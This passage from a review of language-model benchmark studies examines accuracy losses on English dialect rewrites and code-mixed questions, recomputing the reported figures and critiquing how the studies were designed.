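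Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used such a program to rewrite the questions from three benchmarks in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian, Singaporean and Southern English. They left the answers and any supporting text in standard English. The benchmarks were BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google; SciQ, which has science exam questions; and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They tested Mistral 7B (2023), Gemma-2B (2024) and GPT-4o-mini (2024), which are all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

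### How Multi-VALUE rewrites a sentence

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) gave the program, Multi-VALUE, 189 rules covering 50 dialects, based on a linguists' atlas of how English grammar varies around the world. The program first identifies each word's grammatical role in a sentence, then applies a rule if the sentence contains the structure that the rule changes.

One rule produces a Singaporean form of the passive. Given "The tenant was scolded by the landlord", the program would:

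1. Take the subject: "The tenant"
2. Add "give": "The tenant give"
3. Add whoever did the scolding: "The tenant give the landlord"
4. Add the main verb in its basic form: "The tenant give the landlord scold"

A reader who doesn't know this construction might think that the tenant gave the landlord something.

The program always applies rules that are obligatory in the dialect, applies rare ones 30% of the time, and applies those in between 60% of the time. Several rules can change the same sentence. For example, "She is always studying" can become "She always be studying" in African American English.

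Native speakers accepted most of the individual rules, but mistakes add up when several rules are applied to the same sentence. When Ziems and colleagues had speakers check altered questions from a reading test, 82.7% of the Chicano English questions passed, but only 66.1% of the Indian English ones did. Of the 72 speakers who helped check the rules, only one spoke African American English and none spoke Singaporean English.

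These mistakes can exaggerate the effect of a dialect. RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, scored 81.8 on the reading test in standard English and 76.1 on the program's Indian English version. After speakers corrected that version, RoBERTa scored 77.7, so the loss shrank from 5.7 points to 4.1.

### Losses across all the altered questions

In standard English, Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini scored 71.3%, 85.4% and 87.7% on BoolQ, and 34.1%, 61.3% and 71.5% on MMLU. All three scored at least 94% on SciQ.

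Pan and colleagues compare standard English scores on all the questions with dialect scores on only the questions that the program changed. This matters most for Chicano English, because the program changed only 6,772 of the 11,672 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini appears to fall from 71.5% to 65.4%, a loss of 6.1 percentage points and the largest in the paper's main comparison. But it answered only 66.5% of those 6,772 questions correctly in standard English, so the loss on the same questions was 1.1 points.

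The paper gives enough counts to correct all the comparisons in this way. These are the corrected changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Dialect | BoolQ, Gemma | BoolQ, Mistral | BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini | MMLU, Gemma | MMLU, Mistral | MMLU, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | −0.9 | −1.4 | −1.1 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Appalachian | −1.7 | −2.5 | −2.1 | +0.6 | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| Southern | −2.4 | −2.3 | −2.1 | +0.1 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
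| African American | −3.7 | −2.8 | −1.9 | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Indian | −3.2 | −4.2 | −2.3 | +0.7 | −1.8 | −2.7 |
| Singaporean | −4.9 | −5.6 | −3.2 | 0.0 | −2.8 | −2.8 |

On SciQ, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points. Most of the losses were small, but apart from Gemma on MMLU, every model did worse in every dialect on every benchmark.

Gemma's MMLU scores are very weak evidence about the effect of dialect. Gemma scored about 34%, and with four options per question, a model could get that score by knowing 12% of the answers and guessing the rest. A change of grammar therefore had little room to lower its score.

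### Why keeping only correct answers inflates the loss

Pan and colleagues put more weight on a second analysis, which keeps only the questions that a model first answered correctly in standard English. Their reasoning is that these show most clearly where a model can help a speaker of standard English but not a speaker of the dialect. The starting score is 100% by definition, and the losses are much larger:

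| Dialect | BoolQ, Gemma | BoolQ, Mistral | BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini | MMLU, Gemma | MMLU, Mistral | MMLU, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicano | −6.1 | −4.4 | −3.3 | −10.7 | −7.1 | −4.8 |
| Appalachian | −8.0 | −6.4 | −5.2 | −13.2 | −7.0 | −6.2 |
| Southern | −9.9 | −6.9 | −5.2 | −16.9 | −7.4 | −7.6 |
| African American | −14.1 | −8.1 | −5.0 | −15.6 | −7.7 | −7.7 |
| Indian | −13.1 | −9.8 | −6.4 | −18.7 | −8.8 | −9.2 |
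| Singaporean | −16.7 | −11.8 | −7.7 | −21.6 | −10.1 | −11.2 |

This method exaggerates the harm because some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among four options gets about 25 of 100 questions right. If it guesses again after the wording changes, it will still get about 25 right, but only about six of those will be questions it got right the first time. An analysis of only the 25 questions it first got right would report a loss of about 75 percentage points, even though the new wording did no harm.

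Similarly, of the MMLU questions Gemma answered correctly in standard English, it got 15.6%, or about 594, wrong in African American English. But it also got about 610 right that it had got wrong in standard English. Its overall accuracy therefore hardly changed, yet the second analysis counts only the answers that went from right to wrong.

Stronger models guess less, so the bias is smaller for them but doesn't disappear. On MMLU in Singaporean English, GPT-4o-mini lost about 930 correct answers and gained about 600, a net loss of roughly 330. This is the 2.8-point loss in the first table, compared with 11.2 points in the second.

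A paraphrase in standard English would provide the missing control. Researchers could repeat each question the model first answered correctly, once in the dialect and once in a standard English paraphrase that changes about as many words. If the model lost 13% of its correct answers with the paraphrase and 15% with the dialect, the dialect could account for only 2 percentage points of the loss. Counting answers that change from wrong to right, as well as those that change from right to wrong, also removes the bias and requires no new questions.

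### Which grammatical rules do the most harm

Pan and colleagues also applied the rules one at a time and examined three that several dialects share. The first, which linguists call existential "it", replaces "there" with "it", as in the ethanol question. The second drops the copula, the form of "be" that links a subject to its description. The third replaces "you" with "y'all".

| Rule | Example | Questions it could change | Change in accuracy |
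|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "it" | "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid" | 1,629 | −3.1 points |
| "Y'all" | "can y'all drive with a beer in texas" | 1,377 | −1.3 points |
| Dropped copula before a noun | "Alpha emission a type of what?" | 5,911 | −1.0 points |

GPT-4o-mini got all three examples right in standard English and wrong after the change. The second example is a poor test, though, because "y'all" normally addresses a group, while "you" in the original means anyone.

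According to the paper's abstract, these three rules account for most of the loss in several dialects. In the detailed results, each rule accounts for at least 45% of the loss in the dialects examined, and for 64–85% in African American, Appalachian and Southern English. But those shares cover only questions that contain the relevant structure and that the model first answered correctly, and most questions contain none of the three structures. If the losses in the table are added up and spread over all the altered questions, the three rules account for only about a quarter of the overall loss for African American English, a rough estimate that ignores any interaction between the rules.

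A grammar rule that lowers accuracy less can still matter more if it applies to more questions. Leaving out prepositions, as in Singaporean English, lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, but the rule could apply to 28,036 questions.

Keeping only initially correct answers also distorts each rule's share of the loss. If any small edit can overturn a lucky guess, the first rule applied will overturn many of them and appear to explain a large part of the loss. A test of three Singaporean rules fits this explanation. Across all questions where the three could apply together, the separate losses added up to 1.2 points, but the loss from applying all three was 2.0. Among the initially correct answers, the separate losses added up to 8.3 points, but the combined loss was only 5.8, probably because each rule overturned many of the same shaky answers.

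### Perplexity

One possible reason for the losses is that dialect grammar is unfamiliar to the models. Researchers often use perplexity to measure this, as in the tests on old Italian and Russian. Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict.

Pan and colleagues measured perplexity with a separate model trained on public web text. On SciQ, average perplexity rose from about 47 in standard English to 94 in Chicano English, 241 in African American English and 1,196 in Singaporean English. Accuracy also tended to fall least in Chicano English and most in Singaporean English.

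The link between perplexity and lost accuracy is much weaker between benchmarks. Singaporean grammar raised perplexity 25-fold on SciQ and 13-fold on BoolQ, yet the models lost more accuracy on BoolQ. Perplexity also rises with the number of changes to a sentence, and each change the program makes could damage the question. The pattern across dialects therefore doesn't show that unfamiliarity causes the errors.

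Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They added typos and other small errors to standard English problems until their perplexity exceeded that of versions written by speakers of African American English. At similar perplexity, the two larger models tested, Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3-Medium, did worse on the dialect than on the misspelled text. So for these models, something besides unpredictable wording made the dialect versions harder.

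### Questions rewritten by language models

A language model can produce more natural dialect than a set of rules can, but it may also change the content of the question. For *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 12 benchmarks in African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and Singaporean English. They tested five models with and without an instruction to think step by step.

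The most dramatic results are on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are the scores for African American English:

| Model | Direct, dialect | Direct, standard | Step by step, dialect | Step by step, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o | 57.3% | 89.3% | 85.6% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.9% | 89.5% | 84.1% | 90.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5% | 89.5% | 66.3% | 90.2% |
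| Llama 3 8B | 56.3% | 58.4% | 75.8% | 58.3% |

GPT-4o-mini's 53-point gap disappears when the model reasons step by step. The comparison has too many problems to show that reasoning helps a model interpret unfamiliar grammar, though this is a possible explanation.

Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's score by almost 20 points in the dialect but not at all in standard English. That would be very odd if the two tests differed only in dialect. GPT-4o-mini's direct scores are also nearly the same in all five dialects, from 32.6% to 35.5%, although the dialects differ greatly. One possible explanation is that the models wrote out their working in some tests but not in others, in which case the gap would partly measure the effect of reasoning.

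The standard English and dialect scores also seem to cover different sets of questions. Gupta and colleagues removed rewrites that were too similar to the originals, including 16% of the GSM8K problems in African American English and 57% of those in Indian English. Yet Llama's standard English scores are identical for every dialect, which would be very unlikely if they covered only the remaining problems. On a programming benchmark, only 25 problems in Indian English remained. A single run on 25 problems can only give a multiple of 4%, but GPT-4o-mini's standard English score is 94.07%.

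The BoolQ results are more believable. GPT-4o-mini's direct score was 86.7% in African American English and 88.4% in standard English, a loss of 1.7 points. Pan's group, using rule-based rewriting, found a loss of 1.9 points for the same model, dialect and benchmark.

Some model-written dialect causes larger losses. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 2,850 MMLU questions with 11 grammatical features of African American English, then asked seven models to reason before answering. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1% in social science, from 80.4% to 68.7% in the humanities and from 82.1% to 74.5% in science and technical subjects. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model lost between 3.8 and 6.4 points, compared with 1.6 in the rule-based test.

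Some of these losses may come from questions whose meaning changed when they were rewritten in dialect. When the researchers converted the questions back into standard English, 93.7% had the same meaning as the originals. Even if GPT-4 Turbo had gone from right to wrong on all of the other 6.3%, that would explain less than half of its 14.2-point loss in social science. However, a model may repair a garbled question while converting it back, so more than 6.3% could have been damaged. Native speakers found the rewriting realistic, but they judged simple sentences written by GPT-4, not exam questions.

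Here too, a standard English paraphrase by the same model would show how much accuracy falls when a model rewrites an exam question without changing the dialect. *Trans-EnV* (2025), which also relies on model rewriting, reports significant losses in accuracy for seven models across 38 varieties of English.

### Questions rewritten by speakers

The best evidence on natural dialect comes from the rest of the study by Lin and colleagues. They hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, maths, logic and planning. Other African American English speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and speakers of other dialects checked that no essential information was lost. The researchers tested models on the problems in late 2024. The problems test reasoning more than factual knowledge.

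| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |

The planning problems, which ask how long a set of overlapping tasks will take, account for about 80% of GPT-4o's loss without step-by-step reasoning. Its score on them fell from 78.3% in standard English to 31.2% in the dialect, while its losses on the other kinds of problem were 5 points or less. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 66.2% on the planning problems in the dialect. As with GSM8K, reasoning didn't raise the standard English score, but here both versions covered the same problems, so this is better evidence that reasoning can narrow a gap. Asking models to rephrase a problem in standard English before solving it also helped, but did not close the gap.

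Speakers changed much more than grammar. One replaced "encode the answer" with "wrap it up". Another began a programming task with "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's required name, and GPT-4o treated this as a general statement instead of an instruction to use that name. Accuracy fell less when the researchers inserted dialect grammar by rule than when speakers rewrote the questions. Rule-based tests may therefore underestimate the difficulty of natural dialect, although mistakes in the rule-generated text can exaggerate it.

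More recent dialect research measures other things. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) finds that six open models favour standard English even when the user writes in African American English, but preferring one wording doesn't show that a model will get the facts wrong. *DialectLLM* (2026) finds that even Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, has trouble identifying dialects. The paper argues that a model can't reliably understand a request if it can't tell whether the user is speaking Canadian, Nigerian or Philippine English. That seems too strong, since someone can understand the ethanol question without knowing where the speaker comes from.

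## Factual questions asked in two languages at once

Someone who speaks Hindi and English might ask, "Mere paas breach of contract ke liye kitne years hain?", meaning "How many years do I have for breach of contract?" Hindi supplies the grammar of this sentence, so linguists call Hindi the matrix language. English, which supplies only some of the words, is the embedded language. In "How many saal do I have for breach of contract?" the roles are reversed.

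In January 2026, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues released *CodeMixQA*, a large set of factual questions that mix English with another language, in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* They had GPT-5.2 produce the questions by rewriting each of the 1,000 short recall questions in SimpleQA Verified. The set covers 12 languages besides English. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu each appear both in their own script and in Latin letters, which makes 16 variants.

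### Four ways of mixing

GPT-5.2 rewrote every question in four ways, so there are 64,000 mixed questions in all:

- In random switching, it replaced words or phrases with no rule about which ones.
- In selective switching, it tried to make the result sound natural.
- In the first kind of grammar forcing, it kept English grammar and inserted words from the other language.
- In the second kind, it used the other language's grammar and inserted English words.

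For example, the English-grammar version of one question begins "What month and year did la canción 'My Name' appear", and the Spanish-grammar version begins "¿En qué mes y año apareció la canción 'My Name'".

Speakers of each language, nearly all native, rated the rewrites of 100 questions from 1 to 5 for naturalness and accuracy. Accuracy meant how well a rewrite kept the original question's content.

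| Method | Naturalness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.53 | 4.27 |
| Selective | 3.68 | 4.22 |
| English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 |
| Other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 |

Nine of the 12 languages had only one rater, so comparisons between languages are unreliable. But in every language, raters preferred the other language's grammar to English grammar. French with English grammar scored lowest for naturalness, at 1.09. In the French questions, GPT-5.2 often switched languages for a single article or preposition, which bilingual speakers rarely do.

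Some of the rewrites don't mix languages. The Spanish-grammar question about the song contains no English apart from names, and one of the Chinese "mixed" questions is the English original. The Urdu rater found that GPT-5.2 had sometimes answered the question instead of rewriting it, and in one case it declined to identify a linguist's wife. These faults can exaggerate the loss of accuracy, as they can with the rewritten dialect questions.

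### Measuring how mixed a sentence is

Winata and colleagues used two standard measures. For a sentence of *N* words, with *L* words in its most common language and *P* places where the language changes:

- Code-Mixing Index = (*N* − *L* + *P*) / *N*
- Switch-Point Fraction = *P* / (*N* − 1)

The Hindi question at the start of this section has 10 words, six Hindi and four English. The language changes four times: before "breach", after "contract", and on either side of "years". Its Code-Mixing Index is (10 − 6 + 4) / 10 = 0.80. There are nine boundaries between words, so its Switch-Point Fraction is 4/9, or 0.44.

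The Code-Mixing Index can exceed 1, so it is not a percentage. A sentence in which five Hindi and five English words alternate would score (10 − 5 + 9) / 10 = 1.4. The index also doesn't show which language is more common. A sentence with six English words, four Hindi words and four switches would score 0.80, as would one with the word counts reversed, although the first might be easier for a model trained mostly on English.

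### How much accuracy the models lost

The researchers tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. These are the scores, in percent, on the English originals and on average across all the mixed versions:

| Model | English | Mixed | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 36.8 | 3.3 | 8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.3 | 22.2 | 6.1 | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.7 | 20.8 | 2.9 | 12% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.3 | 16.5 | 5.8 | 26% |
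| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5 | 17.2 | 2.3 | 12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.0 | 11.4 | 1.6 | 12% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.9 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 8.6 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 23% |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 4% |

The paper gives the average loss as about 11%, which is a relative loss. That figure probably comes from averaging the 11 relative losses, which gives just under 12%. In percentage points, the average loss is only 2.3, because most of the models answered few questions correctly to begin with.

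Qwen3 4B answered only about 84 of the 1,000 English questions correctly, so its score had little room to fall, and its steady score is not good evidence that it handles mixed language well. GPT-4.1's drop in score is more informative. It scored lower than in English on 63 of the 64 combinations of variant and method.

It is unclear how many of the lost correct answers became confident errors. The grader, another language model, marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but the paper doesn't report the last two separately. GPT-4.1's 3.3-point drop could be due entirely to abstaining more often.

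### Results by language and script

GPT-4.1 did best on Indonesian (38.5%), French (38.4%) and Italian (38.4%), and worst on Toba Batak (33.6%), a language of Sumatra. The Toba Batak rewrites were also the least faithful, with accuracy ratings below 3 for all four methods. GPT-4.1 may be weak in Toba Batak, but GPT-5.2 apparently wrote it badly too, so some of the drop in accuracy probably comes from poorly written questions.

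People often type Indian languages in Latin letters because it is easier, though there is no standard spelling. The Bengali version of "surgeon", for example, can come out as "sarjon". Winata and colleagues found no clear overall difference between scripts, but individual models did differ. Each cell gives the score in the language's own script, then in Latin letters:

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-4.1 |
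|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 15.8 → 17.4 | 23.6 → 19.3 | 35.3 → 35.7 |
| Hindi | 17.8 → 18.6 | 23.4 → 21.6 | 37.4 → 37.4 |
| Marathi | 16.7 → 17.6 | 23.1 → 18.4 | 35.7 → 35.1 |
| Urdu | 17.3 → 17.7 | 21.1 → 21.2 | 36.0 → 36.7 |

Llama did slightly better with Latin letters in all four languages, while GPT-OSS 120B did much worse with them in Bengali and Marathi. Averaging over models hides this difference, so a tester should try both scripts on the model being tested.

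### Does denser mixing help?

Winata and colleagues report that accuracy tended to be higher when questions mixed the two languages more densely. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, and the claim seems to rest mainly on the English-grammar questions, which had the highest Code-Mixing Index in seven of the 12 language pairs and the highest average score across models.

They led only slightly, at 14.9% compared with 14.4–14.6% for the other three methods. They were the best of the four for only five of the 11 models, though these included GPT-4.1 and both GPT-OSS models. Llama 3.3 did worst on them.

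The four Indian languages allow a better test, because their English-grammar questions were the least mixed or tied for least mixed. If denser mixing raised scores, these questions should have scored lowest. The scores below are averages over the 11 models for questions in each language's own script.

| Language | Index, English grammar | Index, other methods | Score, English grammar | Score, other methods |
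|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.60 | 0.60–0.67 | 15.1 | 14.0–14.6 |
| Hindi | 0.35 | 0.45–0.55 | 14.8 | 15.0–15.3 |
| Marathi | 0.67 | 0.72–0.78 | 15.1 | 14.2–14.5 |
| Urdu | 0.61 | 0.68–0.74 | 14.7 | 13.6–14.1 |

Only Hindi fits the density explanation. In the other three languages, English grammar did best despite the lower density.

A larger share of English is a more likely cause. In a sample of *CodeMixQA* questions, English made up about 59% of the text in the versions with English grammar and 40% in those with the other language's grammar (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*). *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey on code-switching, cites a similar asymmetry in earlier work, in which foreign words in an English text tend to lower performance, while English words in a foreign text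 often raise it.

The Japanese results show that the effects of density and English can be hard to separate. The Japanese-grammar questions have an index of only 0.20, so they are nearly pure Japanese, and GPT-OSS 120B scored 17.9% on them. The English-grammar questions have an index of 0.63, and the model scored 28.5% on them, slightly above its score on the English originals. One of the paper's examples suggests why. It is an ordinary English question about emigration to Ontario, followed by the Japanese question ending *desu ka*.

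That example also casts some doubt on the density figures. It has 14 English words and one switch, so its Code-Mixing Index is about 0.13 if *desu ka* counts as one word, far below the average of 0.63. One example can't show that the average is wrong, but a program labelled the language of each word or piece of a word, and short pieces are easy to mislabel, which would add false switches.

Another test found that scores fell as mixing increased. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) covers seven tasks in four Indian languages mixed with English and written in Latin letters. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% on the unmixed baseline, 63.4% at the lowest level of mixing (25%) and 61.2% at the highest (75%). Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 61.4% to 56.2% and then 54.1%. Most of each drop occurred between the baseline and 25% mixing. The tasks include recognising harmful content as well as answering questions, so the results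 may not apply to factual recall.

To separate the two causes, a tester could keep the share of English fixed and vary only the number of switches. For instance, two questions could each have six Hindi and four English words, with one switch in the first and seven in the second. The second would probably sound odd, so the tester would also want to check how natural the questions sound.

### Errors in the reasoning

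Winata and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested reasoned in English even when most of the question was in another language. This may not reduce accuracy. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026), a study of models that switch languages while reasoning, answers were more often correct when English was the matrix language.

Winata and colleagues then used GPT-OSS 120B to check Qwen3 30B's reasoning for nine kinds of error. They found more errors on mixed-language questions than on the English originals, most often unsupported claims, unjustified conclusions and ambiguous facts.

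This is weak evidence about what goes wrong. The judge itself lost 6.1 points on the same mixed questions, so it may have misread some of them. The paper reports no comparison with human judgments. The error categories also fit recall questions poorly, because the judge's instructions define an unsupported claim as one made without explanation or data in the reasoning, and a model that correctly recalls a date usually has no explanation to give.

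The error counts also don't match the scores. The judge found far fewer errors when the mixed questions were written in Latin letters, but Qwen3 30B answered fewer of those questions correctly in Bengali, Marathi and Urdu, and did about equally well in Hindi.

### Newer models

Park and colleagues gave three newer or stronger models about 2,900 *CodeMixQA* questions in nine languages, along with the English originals. They scored each response from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the reference answer, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

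| Model | English | Mixed | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.6 | 17.7 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.0 | 16.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4 | 20.8 | 7.6 |

Gemini's score fell the most but was still the highest on mixed-language questions. The prompt told the models to answer in English, but if they sometimes replied in Hindi or Korean, the scoring would have marked those answers wrong even when they were correct.

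Ten open models lost an average of 3.5 points on questions with English grammar and 6.2 on those with the other language's grammar, and all ten lost more on the second kind. This 2.7-point gap is much larger than the half-point gap in the original study. It is a problem for bilingual users, since the versions that sound most natural to them were harder for these models.

Park and colleagues also looked inside the open models, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The numbers for a mixed question were closer to those for the English version when it had English grammar, and closer to those for the other language's version when it had that language's grammar. The difference was smaller but still present among questions that were 40–60% English. The researchers did not repeat the accuracy comparison on those questions, so the share of English could still explain the lower scores.

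The researchers then shifted the model's internal representations of the non-English words towards those of the English words in the same question. This raised Qwen3.6-35B's average score on mixed questions from 15.8 to 17.5, while a shift in a random direction raised it only to 16.1. The shift adds no facts, so the model had probably stored some of the answers it failed to give. The gain was small, though, and most of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

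*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) found that GPT-6 Luna lost only 1.1 points on code-mixed text, whereas the older Gemma 3 27B lost 12.9. Newer models seem to handle some mixed text better, but detecting satire is quite different from recalling facts. None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 on matched factual questions in English and in mixed language.

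Comparing mixed-language questions with English ones can't show whether the mixing itself lowers accuracy. In *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found that nine open models were within about 5 points of their English accuracy on mixed questions, but up to 50 points below it on questions entirely in an Indian language.

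### Spoken questions

The largest losses in accuracy occur in speech. *CS3-Bench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models that listen to a spoken question and reply aloud. The 362 knowledge questions were mostly in Mandarin but contained English words, and each had a fully English version. A program generated the speech.

| Model | English | Mandarin with English words | Points lost |
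|---|---|---|---|
| VocalNet-ML | 77.1% | 26.2% | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.8% | 42.0% | 34.8 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 61.6% | 28.2% | 33.4 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 67.7% | 37.9% | 29.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.8% | 51.4% | 28.5 |
| Kimi-Audio | 80.4% | 52.8% | 27.6 |
| VITA-Audio | 49.5% | 37.0% | 12.4 |

The researchers' own averages show that three of the seven models lost 30 points or more and another three came close, although the researchers write that six lost that much. These losses are still several times larger than those on written questions.

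Speech recognition may account for much of the difference. A model that mishears "La Quebrada", a cliff in Mexico, can't answer a question about it, even if it has learned the relevant facts. Liu and colleagues name errors in recognizing the English words as a primary cause of wrong answers, particularly because many of these words are rare names. This explanation is plausible given *Direct Preference Optimization for English-Mandarin Code-Switching Speech Recognition in Audio LLMs* (Nguyen, Won and colleagues, 2026), which found that audio models asked to transcribe mixed speech sometimes left out one of the languages, translated it or made up words.

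*CS3-Bench* also describes an attempt to fix the problem in VocalNet-ML. Further training on mixed speech and translations raised the model's accuracy from 26.2% to 42.0%. Training it to write down the English words before answering raised this only to 43.4%, or about five more correct answers. The extra training data could have helped the model hear the words, connect the two languages or both, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the original loss came from mishearing.

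The questions were also unusually hard to recognise from speech, because the researchers kept only those that would be difficult to phrase in pure Mandarin, which left many foreign names and technical terms, such as "CRISPR-Cas9". Giving the same models the same questions as text would show how much of the loss in accuracy remains without speech recognition.

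## Whether the mixing or the underlying language causes the errors

Mixing English and Arabic in a question can appear to lower or raise a model's accuracy, depending on whether the mixed question is compared with the English version or the Arabic one. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, scored 0.70 on a group of benchmarks in English, 0.61 on the Arabic versions, and 0.66 when English nouns were inserted into the Arabic. Mixing therefore appears to lower the score by 4 percentage points compared with English, but to raise it by 5 compared with Arabic.

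Winata and colleagues compared mixed-language questions only with English ones, so the average relative loss of about 11% they found may come partly from the models' weakness in the other languages.

### Swapping nouns or random words

The Llama scores come from *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight open models on three benchmarks available in English, Arabic, German, French and Chinese. Belebele has multiple-choice questions about short passages. MMLU, also used in the dialect studies, has no passages and tests recall. In XNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The paper weights its averages by number of questions, so MMLU, which has by far the most, affects them most.

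They mixed the languages in two ways. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced nouns with the matching words from a translation. It had to follow two principles from linguistics: a switch may occur only where the grammars of both languages allow it, and the matrix language must keep control of the sentence's structure. In the second, they replaced about 20% of the words at random and ignored grammar. Here is how each method might change a simple question:

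- Original: "Which organ removes waste from the blood?"
- French nouns: "Which organe removes déchets from the sang?"
- Random swap: "Quel organ removes waste from the blood?"

Random swaps generally did no more harm than foreign nouns, although Mohamed and colleagues had expected them to do more because people don't mix languages that way. Llama 70B scored 0.66 or 0.67 with foreign nouns and 0.67 or 0.68 with random swaps. Across the eight models and four languages, random swaps gave the higher score in 20 of 32 comparisons and the lower score in three.

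Grammar may still matter, because the two methods may have changed different amounts of meaning. In the example, the noun version replaces three important words, while the random version replaces one that hardly matters. A fair test would swap the same number of nouns in both versions and break the grammatical rules in only one.

Llama 70B lost 4 points with Arabic nouns and 4 with German ones, although German is much closer to English. The researchers had also expected languages less like English to cause bigger losses.

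### Scores between the two languages

For Arabic, the study gives scores for all four versions of the questions:

| Model | English | English with Arabic nouns | Arabic with English nouns | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
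| Llama 8B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama 70B | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Every model scored lower on both mixed versions than on English, but higher than on Arabic. English nouns helped Mistral 7B the most, raising its score from 0.35 to 0.48. Guessing would score between 0.25 and 0.33 on these benchmarks, so Mistral could answer few of the Arabic questions. The English nouns probably gave it words it could use. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, gained only 0.01.

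If a model has more trouble with Arabic words than with English ones, we would expect its score on mixed text to fall between its scores on the two languages. Such a score doesn't show that mixing adds errors of its own, though it doesn't rule that out. A lower score on the mixed version than on either single-language version would be stronger evidence that mixing does.

The largest models scored lower on English questions with French nouns than on questions entirely in English or French. Qwen 72B scored 0.69 in English and 0.68 in French, but 0.65 in English with French nouns. Weak French can't explain this drop, because the model did better when the whole question was in French. Llama 70B shows the same pattern with French and German, but its mixed scores are only 0.01 below its fully French and German scores, a difference that could be due to rounding. Putting English nouns into French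 questions didn't lower either model's score.

So mixing itself may have lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points, at least in one direction. Faulty swaps could also explain a drop this small. Bilingual readers and GPT-4o compared ways of producing the mixed text and picked the better ones, but that doesn't show that the rewritten questions kept their original meaning.

Mixing in four languages instead of two made little difference. When Mohamed and colleagues replaced the nouns in MMLU with French and German ones, Llama 70B's score fell from 0.77 to 0.70. It was also 0.70 when the nouns came from French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

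### Instructions and extra training

The researchers added an instruction that described the model as an expert in code-switched text, named the two languages and asked for the best answer. Qwen 72B's score on English with Chinese nouns rose from 0.65 to 0.72, higher than its 0.69 on ordinary English, but Llama 70B's score on the same questions fell from 0.67 to 0.50.

The short instruction probably changed how Llama responded to multiple-choice questions in general, rather than making it so much worse at reading Chinese nouns. Qwen's improvement could have the same explanation. The English baseline had no such instruction, so the study can't show whether the improvement came from better handling of mixed language or from a better prompt.

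Extra training gave smaller but steadier gains. Mohamed and colleagues trained Llama 8B to write a mixed sentence from an English sentence and its translation, using about 14,600 examples made from TED talk transcripts. Its benchmark score rose by 0.04 on English with Arabic nouns and by 0.03 on English with French nouns. Each gain recovered less than half of the original loss.

### Hindi and Hinglish

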